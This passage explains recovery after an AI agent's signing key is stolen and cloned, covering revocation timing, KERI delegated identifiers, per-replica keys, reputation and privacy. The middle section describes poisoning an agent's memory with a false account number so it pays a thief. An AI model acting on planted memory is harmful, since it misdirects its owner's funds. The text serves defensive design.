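The clone can also sign an order on day 8 and date it day 4. The 1F916 Protocol Project's log shows whether an event came before or after the revocation, but not when the clone signed an order that it sent straight to a bank. Banks should therefore reject any order signed with the old key unless they can show that it existed before day 6.

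The project's statement that this period can be limited but not eliminated applies to each part of the timeline. If the firm had prepared a revocation in advance, it could have sent it on day 5 and prevented the clone's last agreement. Better detection would have shortened the three days before that. Like short-lived credentials, replacing the signing key on a schedule limits the period even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the thief can't also copy each new key.

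### What a new key does not repair

A new key stops the clone from signing as the agent, but the clone may still have the agent's other passwords and API keys. The firm has to replace each of these separately, and it can't take back supplier prices or private messages that the thief has already seen.

The agent's memory may also be wrong. If the thief had malware on the original's machine, or the two instances shared a mailbox or an online notebook, the thief could have added a false note saying Hallam Paper has a new account number. The agent would then use its new key to sign a valid payment to the thief.

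A memory seal in the 1F916 Protocol Project's log doesn't expose the false note, because it doesn't show that the sealed contents were true. The safest version of the memory is one sealed before the theft, but restoring it removes the genuine notes made since then, including the record of four payments. The firm has to restore the payment records from its bank statements. The project also advises agents to treat recalled memory as information to reconsider and never as instructions.

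Recovering an identity doesn't recover its data. The AT Protocol project tells users to regularly back up their posts, files and preferences, because a user with a rotation key can move the identity to a new host but can't force an uncooperative old host to hand over the data.

The second bank made the loan in good faith, and KERI doesn't cancel such agreements. According to Trust over IP, an owner remains responsible for signatures made with a stolen key and may have to answer for the harm. Recovery repairs the log for future verifiers, but verifiers that accepted the clone's events before the recovery have still seen them. Whether the firm has to repay the loan depends on its contracts and the law, not on the log.

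Revocation can also affect legitimate agents. In Beyer's architecture, revoking one step in a chain of delegation invalidates every step after it. This shuts out any helper agents the original appointed before the theft, as well as those the clone appointed, so the firm has to authorise the genuine ones again. Beyer does not specify how verifiers would learn of the revocation.

### Separate keys for planned copies

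An owner who runs several replicas can avoid much of this confusion by giving each one its own key and a signed record of its parent. If nobody shares a key on purpose, two instances using the same key indicate a problem.

KERI's delegated identifiers could provide such a record. Each replica creates its own key after it starts. Its first event includes the firm's identifier, and the firm puts a digest of that event in its own log. A thief can't add a replica without the firm's signature, and the firm can't claim an agent whose first event doesn't include the firm's identifier. The firm can approve ten replicas at once with a single event in its log.

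Beyer describes the result as a family tree, in which one instance may have copies of its own. A firm that wants to limit the damage from a theft should authorise each replica directly. If replica A authorises A1 and A2 instead, revoking A's authority stops all three.

Separate keys also make recovery less disruptive. If ten replicas share a key and a thief copies one replica, the firm has to revoke the key for all ten. With separate keys, it can stop that replica and keep the other nine running, after checking that the thief didn't reach their files.

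The new keys start without a reputation. If a marketplace gives large contracts only to agents with 50 completed jobs, ten new replicas would need 500 jobs between them to qualify, unless the marketplace lets them inherit their parent's record. If each inherits it in full, an owner can turn one good record into ten and use them to outvote others. The marketplace could instead keep one record for the whole family, but then one bad replica harms the rest. The 1F916 Protocol Project forbids its registries to calculate reputation scores, so each verifier would have to decide how much weight to give a statement about the parent when judging its replica.

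Managing access also takes more work. If ten replicas use eight services, the firm has to register 80 keys instead of eight, and later remove them. It also has to divide the agent's permissions, because ten replicas that may each spend $50 an hour can together spend $500. Under Beyer's rule that replication creates no new authority, the replicas would have to share the original $50, which requires a common co-signer or a limit of $5 an hour each.

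A public family tree also reduces the firm's privacy, because competitors can see how many replicas it runs and when it adds more. Hiding the parent's name from the public would help, but a bank still needs to see it to tell an authorised replica from a stranger. PLC Directory warns of a similar leak in its own system, where a shared rotation key suggests that two accounts belong to the same person.
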